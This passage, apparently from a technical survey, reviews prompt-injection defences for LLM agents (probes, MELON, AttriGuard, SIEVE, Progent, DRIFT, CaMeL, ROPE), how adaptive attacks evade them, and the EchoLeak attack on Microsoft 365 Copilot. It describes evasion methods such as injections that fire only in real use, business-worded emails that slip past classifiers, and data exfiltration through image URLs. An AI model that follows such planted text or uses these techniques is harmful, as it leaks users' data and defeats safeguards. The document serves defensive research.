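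The distraction effect was not reliable in this setting. On Llama-3-8B, focus scores for benign and attacked AgentDojo inputs largely overlapped, and a long tool output can legitimately draw an agent's attention whether or not it contains an attack. On a small Qwen model, about 42% of attention heads put more weight on the user's task when an injection was present. Attention Tracker discards these heads because it measures only drops in focus.

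Kawasaki and Lee replaced the plain average with a classifier that weights every head and can use changes in both directions. Its average AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.94 when it was trained on that benchmark, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when it was trained on any of three others. Like Kale and Vishwanath's probes, it depended on having examples from the application where it would run. These figures are rough because the AgentDojo test had only 51 samples. Even without them, a detector that flagged nearly every long document in Zou and colleagues' comparison was an unlikely choice for agents that read long files.

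Reading attention can also use a lot of memory. For a 2,048-token prompt, the current form of the method raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, while a probe on hidden states needed 2.2 gigabytes.

### Attacks aimed at the probe

Zou and colleagues ran the most direct adaptive test of a probe among these studies. Their attacker had full access to the agent's model and to the probe, PIShield, and used an automated search to alter each injection so that it would both control the model and evade detection. They tried 100 examples from each of four benchmarks, with 100 rounds of search. PIShield missed 2% of the altered injections on one benchmark and none on the other three. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attacker's two goals conflict, because text that makes a model obey also looks more like an instruction in the model's internal states.

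That is a plausible advantage for a detector of instructions, and it resembles the argument about conserved features. But the test used one kind of search, on short texts, with a modest number of rounds. Perplexity filters also looked strong against early searches, then failed against a better one. The published result includes the share of injections that PIShield missed, but not how many of the altered ones still controlled the model. An attacker may also be able to avoid using instructions, as with the forged bill that passed PIGuard.

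Dong and colleagues' exposure probes kept AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 on two models, but the search they were tested against did not use the probe's score. These AUROCs may also partly reflect the shortcuts that Kale and Vishwanath later found.

Bailey and colleagues, cited by Kale and Vishwanath, showed that attackers can optimise inputs so that the hidden states look harmless to activation monitors. Neither Kale and Vishwanath nor Gupta and Tembey tested an attacker who sees the detector's scores, so error rates against such an attacker may be higher than they report.

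### Anthropic's production probes

Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on live tool outputs across many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath. They cite the company's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety. They also note that companies have put probes for other risks in front of larger classifiers, cutting the cost of checking by more than a factor of ten.

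Most of Anthropic's published results cover several defences together. For its July 2026 system card, Anthropic tested how well an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, resisted prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, put the success rate at about zero when the company combines the model's own training, the probes and Auto Mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code.

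None of these figures shows how much the probes contribute on their own. A model that ignores nearly every injection leaves a probe few successful attacks to catch, as PIGuard's small effect on Claude Haiku 4.5 showed. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a summary of Anthropic's engineering work, describes probes as one of several measures Anthropic uses to influence what an agent tends to do. Anthropic relies on sandboxes, file permissions and network controls to limit what the agent can do if those measures fail.

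## Tests of whether content changes the agent's behaviour

An injection can copy the style of an ordinary email, but it does no harm unless it changes what the agent does. Some detectors therefore run a language model on the content and check whether the model's behaviour changes. This looks promising because nearly all harmful injections should have this effect, however they are worded. Attention-based detectors look for the same influence inside the model, but a behavioural test needs only the model's output, so it also works with closed models. However, the model may behave differently in the test than in real use.

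### DataSentinel's secret task

The simplest behavioural test gives a separate model a small task with a known answer. The detector asks the model to repeat a random string and adds the text under inspection. If the string is missing from the reply, the model probably followed an instruction in the text, so the detector flags the text. With an ordinary model, this method wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of injections optimised by a search program.

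*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by making the detector's model easier to hijack, since a model that follows any instruction it reads misses fewer injections. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, a simulated attacker looks for injections that control the application's model while the detector's model still repeats the string. The second adjusts the detector's model so that it omits the string when it reads those injections but still repeats it when the text is clean.

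The developers tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarisation. Its false-positive rate was close to zero, and it missed at most 7% of injections from existing attacks. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector except the string. They acknowledged that the detector worked less well when the attacker's task was the same as the user's, such as when a spammer wants a spam filter to keep working but give the wrong verdict.

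Nasr and colleagues tested DataSentinel on two of these tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection. The attacker had to make a model perform one task when it had been assigned the other. The attack program was a language model that learned by trial and error, with 32 sessions of five attempts per sample. It had the paper's description of DataSentinel, and its score depended partly on how likely the detector's model was to output the secret string.

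The attack evaded the detector in every case. The hijacked model was over 80% accurate on the attacker's task in both directions, about as accurate as it was with no defence. This figure measures task accuracy, so it is not directly comparable with an attack success rate (ASR). The attack redefined the assigned task instead of openly replacing it. Such text can change how a model classifies a message without disturbing an unrelated task, such as repeating a string.

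Those experiments did not involve tools. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a rival detector, tested DataSentinel on AgentDojo against four fixed attacks. For an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, DataSentinel lowered the average attack success rate only from 16.9% to 14.0%, and utility fell from 57.6% to 51.1%.

### MELON's second run

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests the agent's own model instead of a separate one. It runs the agent once with the user's request and once with the same tool outputs but a neutral task, such as summarising them. Suppose a user asks when the next meeting is, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to email a stranger. If the agent tries to send that email in both runs, MELON stops the agent, because the second run did not include the user's request, so the request cannot be the cause.

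The two runs may make the same tool call at different times, since the agent may finish the user's task before it follows the injection. MELON therefore saves every tool call from the second run and compares each new call in the real run with all of them. It converts the calls to embeddings and raises an alarm if the new call has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any saved call. For emails, it compares the recipients and ignores the message text. A tool call that appears only in the second run does not raise an alarm, because many injections never affect the real run.

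On a GPT-4o agent, MELON lowered the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 16.1% to 0.24%, while utility without an attack fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models. MELON checks only tool calls, and in 73% of these attacks the attacker's goal needed only a written reply, such as advice to make an expensive purchase.

The protection varied between tests, even against fixed attacks. On Llama 3.3 70B, Zhu and colleagues measured a fall in the average attack success rate (ASR) from 28.5% to 1.3%. With a partly different set of attacks, He and colleagues measured a smaller fall, from 15.5% to 10.5%.

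### Injections that work only in real use

Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with the same search program, query limit and AgentDojo cases that they used against trained classifiers. On Llama 3.3 70B, a fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew MELON's design and implementation.

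MELON failed because its second run replaces the user's request with a generic task, so that run can be told apart from real use. If an injection affects the agent only in the real run, the second run produces no matching tool call and MELON raises no alarm. The uninformed search found such injections by chance, while the informed search quickly learned to produce them.

MELON gave somewhat more protection on other models. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 71% of cases, down from 75% without a defence, but the median number of queries needed for a success rose from 58 to 110. Participants in the human competition produced 69 successful injections against MELON. In the one scenario they attacked, their success rate per submission was lower with MELON on five of the six model configurations, falling from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

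The full title of the MELON paper describes the defence as "provable", but the proof does not cover this kind of attack. It concerns a version of MELON that averages the similarity between the real run and n second runs, each with a different neutral task. If the runs are independent, the chance of missing an attack is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

Here θ is the alarm threshold and μ is the expected similarity for an attack. With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 runs, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. But the bound holds only while μ is above θ, and an adaptive attacker can look for text that pushes μ below θ. In that case, more runs make a miss more likely. More runs also require more computation, and this example needs 100 extra runs at every step.

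### AttriGuard's weakened content

MELON removes the user's request but keeps the content. AttriGuard keeps the request and has another language model rewrite each tool output so that it keeps its facts but reads less like a command. This model turns code-like structures into prose, and direct instructions into statements about what the text contains. A stronger setting also removes claims that one action is necessary for another.

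When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard replays that step with the rewritten outputs, leaving the user's request and the agent's earlier actions unchanged. If the agent proposes the same call again, AttriGuard attributes it to the user's request and allows it. If the agent no longer proposes the call, AttriGuard attributes it to the untrusted text, blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task. When the replay uses the same tool with different details, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the request.

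This arrangement still lets the agent use information from the content. Suppose the user asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it is not. The agent can still tell from the rewritten page which of them to email. It would email Carol only if the original page influenced it in some other way, so it should not send that email in the replay.

He and colleagues define the quantity they want to measure as the control effect:

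control effect = log p(call | original outputs) − log p(call | weakened outputs)

If weakening the outputs reduces the probability of a call from 0.9 to 0.009, the control effect is log 100, or about 4.6. These probabilities are not available for closed models, so AttriGuard uses a single replay as a rough substitute.

AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack in 882 AgentDojo cases on each of four models. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, attacks still succeeded 17% to 52% of the time on average, depending on the model. He and colleagues attribute this mainly to cases where the user's own request includes the sensitive action.

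The adaptive test ran a modified version of the search program from Nasr and colleagues on 61 randomly chosen AgentDojo cases. The attacker knew how the defence worked and saw which tool calls it blocked. Each case allowed 200 complete runs of the agent, and a second test on Gemini 2.5 Flash allowed 500. The table includes PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections.

| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Flash | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, 200 evaluations | ASR, 500 evaluations |
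|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack success rate against AttriGuard was 9.8% after 200 evaluations. The sample had only 61 cases, so a rate of 6.6% is four cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%.

All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent open a particular web page. Looking up more information can be sensible in many tasks, so the planted text could mention the page without commanding the agent to visit it. The rewritten text still mentioned the page, and the agent still opened it in the replay. AttriGuard therefore failed where the attacker's goal could pass for part of the user's task.

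The search also targeted the models that rewrite the content and judge the calls, but did not influence them. He and colleagues think these models are harder to hijack because they see less text and have narrower instructions than the agent.

### Judging whether an action is necessary

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, also ask what caused an action, but their detector does not rerun the agent. Before the task begins, a language model reads the user's request and draws up a graph of the tool calls it expects, including where each detail should come from. SIEVE allows a call that clearly matches the graph. It sends any other call to a second check, which calculates

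score = 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × relevance + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

A language model sets the necessity value by judging whether the user's task requires the action. SIEVE approves an action that scores at least 0.8, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user about anything in between. The necessity value affects the score most. An action with a necessity value of 1, the maximum, scores at least 0.7, so SIEVE either approves it or asks the user.

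The main test used AgentLure, a benchmark in which the agent must work out what to do partly from the content it reads. SIEVE lowered the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.94% (19 of 320 attacks). The agent still completed 97.5% of tasks when there was no attack.

Liang and colleagues then gave another language model SIEVE's scoring rule, its decision threshold and a record of how SIEVE had judged the original injection. The model reworded each injection to make the attacker's action seem necessary, and the ASR rose to 7.5% (24 of 320). The model had only one attempt at each injection and could not learn from the result, so the test is weak evidence of how SIEVE would perform against a persistent attacker.

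*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines ideas from MELON and AttriGuard. It compares four runs, with the user's request either present or replaced and the suspicious text either present or removed. When it finds that the suspicious text caused a tool call, it removes the text and lets the agent continue. No fixed attack succeeded in 949 AgentDojo cases on any of three models.

Evidence that AgentSentry withstands adaptive attacks is limited. Zhang and colleagues built 36 attack variants aimed at its mechanisms, but only 19 worked on an undefended agent. AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. The other two succeeded because they presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction for AgentSentry to remove.

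A separate test covered 96 longer workflows, in which an injection might take effect many steps after the agent read it or be spread across several sources. Attacks succeeded in 11 workflows against AgentSentry and in 71 against AttriGuard. In half of the workflows, the attacker tried to make the agent gather more data than the user had asked for and send it to the correct person. The final call looked legitimate because the agent had deviated in earlier steps.

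### Attack budgets and who ran the tests

All the low adaptive success rates come from the defences' own developers:

| Defence | Who ran the attack | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | Outside researchers | 160 per sample | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Outside researchers | Up to 800 per case | 95% ASR on Llama 3.3 70B |
| MELON | AttriGuard's developers | 500 per case | 90% ASR on Gemini 2.5 Flash |
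| AttriGuard | Its own developers | 500 per case | 6.6% ASR on Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| SIEVE | Its own developers | 1 rewrite per injection | 7.5% ASR |
| AgentSentry | Its own developers | 36 variants in total | 2 of 19 working attacks succeeded |

AttriGuard has the strongest evidence of the three newer defences. Its developers' search broke MELON about as often as the outside researchers' search did, so their attack could defeat a weak defence. Another 300 evaluations produced no new successes against AttriGuard. But a better search or skilled people might still succeed, as they have against other defences, so an outside test with human attackers would be more convincing.

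SIEVE's 7.5% cannot be compared with AttriGuard's 6.6%. In the 200-evaluation test, half of the successful attacks on MELON needed more than ten attempts. A test that allowed only one rewrite could have missed most of them, making MELON look much stronger than it was.

### Running costs

A second run roughly doubles the number of model calls, although MELON can do both runs at the same time. In tests on AgentDojo under a fixed attack, He and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 11.5 seconds per task without a defence, 16.6 with MELON, 25.8 with DataSentinel and 32.4 with AttriGuard. On Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard raised the average from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds and doubled the number of tokens the agent's model processed.

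AgentSentry made harmless tasks take 2.2 times as long and use 2.5 times as many tokens. SIEVE adds less overhead because it accepts calls that match its graph without running another model. Its checks accounted for about 27% of the tokens used on harmless AgentLure tasks, and it ran its second check about twice per task.

### Tasks that follow instructions in content

Behavioural tests, like trained classifiers, have the most difficulty with open requests, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list, because the content is supposed to change the agent's behaviour in those cases.

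MELON interrupted 9.3% of harmless AgentDojo tasks on GPT-4o. In all nine of these tasks, the user asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues argue that such requests are a security risk and that MELON was right to stop them, but a user who had written the instructions themselves, for example in a to-do list, would probably disagree.

He et al. consider tasks that delegate fully to untrusted content to be outside AttriGuard's purpose. They removed these tasks from their AgentDojo tests, along with attacks that needed only a written reply. This excluded 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases, so the zero attack success rate on fixed attacks does not apply to them.

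Zhang and colleagues measured false alarms on 97 harmless tasks. Depending on the model, MELON intervened in 14% to 24% of tasks and AttriGuard in 21% to 26%, compared with 2% to 5% for AgentSentry. The agent can continue after AttriGuard blocks a call, so an intervention does not always ruin the task. On GPT-4o, AttriGuard intervened in 26% of tasks, but the share completed fell only from 78% to 73%. Its false alarms may do more harm in long tasks, since every legitimate call has to pass its own replay. On Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard reduced utility by about 20% in AgentDojo's travel application, where a task can require up to 18 tool calls.

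SIEVE usually lets the agent follow delegated instructions, and all 19 original attacks it missed exploited this. In each case, the user asked the agent to follow an outside source, such as a calendar entry or a saved workflow, and the attacker had replaced the source's legitimate instructions. SIEVE had no trusted copy of the instructions to compare with the altered ones. Liang and colleagues note that asking the user may not help, because the user may not know what the original said.

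## Limits on what the agent may do

A forged bill can look exactly like a genuine one, so a detector can't always tell them apart. Some defences therefore restrict the agent instead of trying to recognise attacks. They allow only certain tools for a task, or only certain sources for the details of a tool call. Most still rely on a language model to interpret the user's request, and they differ in how strongly planted text can influence that model.

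### Progent's permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a program that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that a rule forbids or that no rule allows. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

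A language model does write the rules, however. It starts from the user's request and the list of tools. Because requests often leave out details, it can propose new rules after the agent reads a tool output, and planted text could mislead it at that point. Progent therefore compares the set of calls that the old rules allow, A(P), with the set that the new rules allow, A(P′). It applies the new rules automatically only if

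A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to the agent's rules needs approval unless the new rules allow nothing that the old ones blocked. A logic solver compares the two sets of rules, so an attacker who fools the language model still can't gain a permission without approval. Like the guarantee of a monotone malware detector, this one comes from the structure of the system and doesn't depend on recognising attacks.

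On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o agent, but only 1.0% succeeded once Progent was in place. On Agent Security Bench, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests simulated a careless user who approves every request for more permissions. Without updates, the initial rules lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed every rule and request, no attack succeeded, but the test assumed that this person was alert to security risks.

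### DRIFT's plan

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the order of the steps. Before the agent reads anything else, a language model reads the user's request and writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that should complete the task, with a checklist for the arguments of each call. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, a planted request for a flight from London to New York uses the right tool but fails the checklist.

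Plans are often incomplete, so DRIFT allows some departures from them. It always lets the agent make an unplanned call that only reads data. If an unplanned call would change data or affect someone else, such as by sending an email, a language model judges whether it fits the user's request. If the model decides it doesn't, DRIFT asks the user. In the tests, these questions counted as refusals.

Another language model in DRIFT removes instructions from tool outputs when they conflict with the user's request. DRIFT is therefore partly a content filter, and an attacker can try to mislead either of the models that run during the task. In its developers' test on AgentDojo, DRIFT lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 30.7% to 1.4%.

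### Tracking where data came from

Progent checks the value of an argument but doesn't track where the value came from. Information-flow control tracks this by attaching labels to data and keeping them when software copies or combines the data, so a value taken from an untrusted email stays untrusted. Each sensitive action then accepts only data with certain labels. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to security research of the 1970s, including Kenneth Biba's rules for stopping less trusted data from changing more trusted data. FIDES, a system for agents, uses one label for whether data is trustworthy and another for whether it is confidential.

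CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds the whole agent around this idea. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends CaMeL, describes its parts:

1. A language model that sees only the user's request writes a short program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a detail from untrusted text, such as the amount on a bill, a second language model extracts it. This model can't give instructions to the first.
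4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

An injection in the bill can't add a step to the program, but it can change a value that the second model extracts. The tags are meant to stop that value from reaching a sensitive tool.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, leave the agent free to read content and choose its own steps. ROPE checks only calls that change something or send data out, and only their sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. For most of these arguments, the value must appear in full in trusted material, which can be:

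- the user's request or the user's own account identity
- content from a sender whom the user named and whose identity the platform has verified
- the user's own records, such as a list of past orders

Before the task begins, a language model called the router decides which of these sources to accept for each argument. The router never reads tool outputs. If the user says to follow Alice's email, ROPE accepts values in messages from Alice's verified address, but not in a message that is only labeled as hers. ROPE treats an ordinary file or web page as untrusted even if the user named it, because anyone might have written part of it.

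### Paying a bill named in a file

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the water bill in a file called december.txt. The user has never paid this company before, and the request doesn't mention an account number. The genuine bill is for €60, payable to account W. An attacker who can edit the file replaces W with account X and adds an instruction to change the user's password. All four systems let the agent read the file, but they treat its later tool calls differently.

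| System | Pay W, from the genuine file | Pay X, from the altered file | Change the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Allowed if the rules leave the payee open or someone approves W | Allowed if the rules leave the payee open or someone approves X | Blocked unless someone approves a new rule |
| DRIFT | Allowed if the plan takes the payee from the file | Allowed if the plan takes the payee from the file | Blocked unless the judging model thinks it fits the request |
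| CaMeL, if its policy requires a trusted payee | Blocked | Blocked | Not in the program, so never attempted |
| ROPE, with its default rules | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

None of the systems can tell W from X, because both account numbers come from the same place in the same file. Progent may restrict payments to X, the wrong account. If its first rules allow payments to anyone, a new rule that allows payments only to X is narrower, so Progent applies it automatically. If the first rules allow no payments, a rule for X needs approval, which gives the user a chance to notice.

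ROPE can pay the bill if it has a better source for the account number. If the user had paid the company before and asked to pay it again, ROPE could accept W from the payment records, which still wouldn't contain X.

### Why the wording does not matter

For the payee of the water bill, ROPE's check amounts to

allow a payment to v only if v ∈ T

where v is the proposed account and T is the set of values that appear in the accepted trusted material. The attacker's file is not part of that material. The attacker can write the file as a blunt command or as a perfectly ordinary invoice, but T stays the same, so ROPE gives the same answer about X. In the ROPE paper, Ma and colleagues prove this for any fixed value. The router doesn't read untrusted text, so the rule can't change, and untrusted text never enters T.

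ROPE checks the attacker's account number, a conserved feature that the attacker has to keep for the theft to work. A text classifier instead has to infer the attacker's purpose from wording that the attacker can change.

ROPE is still subject to the limit set by overlapping distributions. If a payee appears only in an untrusted file, ROPE blocks it whether it is false or legitimate. Its true-positive and false-positive rates on these payees are therefore both 100%, and the gap between them is zero, as the bound requires when the two cases look identical. ROPE helps when trusted material shows a difference that the file does not.

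The proof also requires that the platform verify senders correctly, that attackers be unable to write to the trusted parts of the user's records, and that developers list every tool and argument that could cause harm. Wording can still influence which calls the agent attempts. An attacker might persuade it to pay the wrong one of the user's existing payees, but not a new account the attacker chooses.

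### AutoDojo's attacks

AutoDojo rewrites injections using only how often each one succeeds. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, it did far worse against systems that limit what the agent may do than against most text filters. The table shows results for a GPT-4o-mini agent.

| Defence | Utility with no attack | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
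| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate overall. AutoDojo's success rate against it did not exceed 1.8% on any of five models. All successes were in the travel application, where one attack goal is only to make the agent recommend a certain hotel.

DRIFT was the only one of the four whose ASR at least doubled on every model. It rose from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma and colleagues attribute this to DRIFT's use of a language model to judge content during the task, since rewording can influence that model. In the ROPE paper's tests on AgentDyn, AutoDojo raised DRIFT's ASR from 7.1% to 28.5% on Qwen3-235B, a large open model.

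Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success at or below 11% in every task category on the three main models. That includes the most open-ended requests, where AutoDojo did best against the text filters on GPT-4o-mini. For many of these requests, Progent and DRIFT permit only tools that read data, so they block a harmful action however the attacker asks for it.

Attack success rates exceeded the 11% ceiling in some tests. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, attacks on the most open requests succeeded against Progent in 5 of 24 cases (20.8%). On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, attacks on such requests succeeded 15.8% of the time against Progent, 14.0% against DRIFT and 3.5% against ROPE.

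Attackers may be able to do better than they did in these tests. To save money, Ma and colleagues optimised the injections against Progent and DRIFT running on a cheaper language model than in the final test. They also found that another adaptive attack did better than AutoDojo against DRIFT. Four of ROPE's five developers also worked on AutoDojo, so ROPE did not face an independent attacker in these tests.

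The ROPE paper also tested attacks with a goal split across several steps and sources. Without a defence, they succeeded 69.8% of the time on Qwen3-235B. DRIFT lowered this to 25.4%, Progent to 15.1% and ROPE to 0%. The attacker's account number still comes from the same place when an attack is split up, even though splitting it can change what the agent tries to do.

### Tasks the agent can no longer finish

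The limits also stop some legitimate work. On AgentDojo, DRIFT reduced utility by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not reduce it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Progent and ROPE reduced utility by up to 7 points on these three models. The losses were larger on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, at about 30 points for DRIFT, 16 for ROPE and 11 for Progent.

CaMeL caused the largest loss of any defence on four of the five models, and its losses ranged from 25 to 51 points. Its developers reported a much smaller loss. With o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. A stronger model may write better programs, which would explain part of the difference.

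AgentDyn is harder for these systems because its tasks often require the agent to change its plan after reading something. In the ROPE paper's tests with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks with no defense, 36.7% with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT, 6.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL, which needs detailed policies written for each application.

Two AgentDyn tasks show why a plan made in advance can fail. In one, the user asked the agent to download a document that Lily had shared by email and send her a summary. DRIFT's checklist contained a guessed address for Lily, so DRIFT blocked the reply to her real address. In the other, the user asked the agent to follow John's emailed instructions for updating some code. DRIFT blocked the first step because it was not in the plan. ROPE allowed both tasks.

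Across both benchmarks and all models, 215 of 411 harmless tasks failed, and ROPE had blocked a call in 96 of those failures. In 83 of the 96, as with the water bill, the value the agent needed appeared only in content that an attacker could have written. For example, one electricity bill went unpaid because its account number appeared nowhere else.

### The June 2026 test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues call such systems "out-of-band" defences because they enforce limits outside the model. They warn that most of the evidence for these defences comes from tests with fixed attacks, against which text filters had also looked strong. In June 2026 they tested Progent by attacking the language model that writes its rules.

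Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the rules. They tested three AgentDojo applications, pairing the first eight user tasks in each with every attack goal. The adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine and necessary part of the task, so that the model would add a rule permitting it. They ran the whole test three times and averaged the attack success rate.

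| Application | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the average ASR to about a sixth of its undefended level, and the adaptive attack did not raise it. The result for office work can't show whether Progent helps, because the agent ignored those injections even without a defence. In banking, the increase from 1.9% to 3.7% is only about one extra success among 72 cases.

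Progent also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under the fixed attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many language model calls. Attacks may have succeeded less often partly because the agent got less done overall.

Narisetty and colleagues say their result is consistent with these defences being harder to beat than text filters, but does not establish it. They tested one defence, one weak model and one hand-written style of attack. They did not try an automated search with access to the model's internals, or an attack that used only permitted tools. They also suspect that the disguise made the injections less persuasive to the agent, so the low attack success rate may be partly due to a weak attack.

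The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks with the model's randomness turned down, so the agreement does not show that the results would hold for other tasks. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools based on this kind of defence.

### Harm through permitted actions

A limit helps only if it is tight enough. When the ROPE paper replaced the router with a fixed policy that accepted any value the agent had read, the attack success rate on AgentDyn rose from 0.3% to 30.6%. Using a weaker router also raised the rate, to 5.8%. That router, Gemini 3 Flash, loosened 67 default rules across 60 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 loosened two. Preventing the router from loosening any defaults reduced the rate to zero, but the agent then completed only 15 to 18% of tasks with the cheaper routers.

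Progent's rules can also become too loose. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that planted text may cause its update step to relax them. The approval step prevents this only if someone examines the requests. On Agent Security Bench, most of the attacks that Progent missed used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools.

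Open requests create a similar difficulty, even with a careful policy. If the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says, the policy must either allow values from the document or stop the agent from finishing the task. ROPE's router can mark an argument as free, which removes the check on where its value came from. Across both benchmarks and all models, 51 fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE, seven of them because the user had left a sensitive detail to content the attacker could edit.

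The other 44 attacks didn't need a forbidden value. In 21 of them, the harm was in the text of a message to an acceptable recipient. For example, a user asked the agent to summarise an article for Alice, and the agent also sent her a phishing link from the article. ROPE approved the recipient because the user had named her. In the remaining 23, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user, so there was no tool call for ROPE to check.

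Progent and CaMeL are not designed to stop false information of this kind. Shi and colleagues left two hotel attacks out of their Progent tests, arguing that someone who controls the information can change it and that even a person could not detect the change. DRIFT's filter looks for instructions that would affect only the reply and removes them, but a false hotel review may contain no instructions.

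Data can also leak indirectly. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of which relies on errors that the attacker deliberately triggers. Tags that track only direct copying would miss these leaks.

### Asking the user

Users can close some of these gaps by giving more detail. If the request to pay the water bill includes account W, all four systems have a trusted account number, and a payment to X no longer matches the request. But the user then has to find the account number, which is part of the work they wanted the agent to do. Some requests can't include such details, because the user doesn't yet know what the document asks for.

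The agent can instead ask for confirmation before a risky action. This would let DRIFT complete some of the tasks that were counted as refused in its tests. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of rule updates needed approval, so the interruptions might be tolerable. But Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them, though they did not measure how quickly this happens.

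Even an attentive user may approve the wrong payment. If the agent asks whether to send €60 to account X, the user may open december.txt to check, and the altered file will also list X. To catch the fraud, the user would need another source for the account number, such as an earlier statement or a phone call to the water company.

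## Email assistants, browsing agents and attacks found in the wild

Most of the results so far come from simulated applications, in which researchers choose the emails, the tools and the attacks. Evidence about real products needs more careful reading, because criminals may never have used a flaw that researchers exploited to make a product leak data in a test, and text planted on a real website to attack agents may never have fooled one. Disguised text gets past classifiers in email assistants much as it does in the laboratory. Nearly all the injections that researchers have found on the open web are crude, partly because of how they searched.

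### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's email and the company files the employee can open. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending a single email. The employee did not have to click on anything. The attack worked if the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email along with confidential material. Copilot then put the confidential data into the web address of an image, which sent the data to the attacker when the employee's software tried to load the image.

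*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the safeguards that failed. Microsoft had built a classifier called XPIA, for "cross-prompt injection attempt", to catch text in emails and documents meant to give Copilot orders. It would have flagged an email that openly told Copilot to drop its instructions, but Aim Security's email read like a business request to its recipient. Office mail is full of such requests, so a classifier that flagged them all would be useless. Two further safeguards, which remove links from Copilot's replies and restrict where images can load from, also had gaps.

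Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. The details became public in June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes limit what an injection can reach or send out, so they can help even when the classifier misses an attack.

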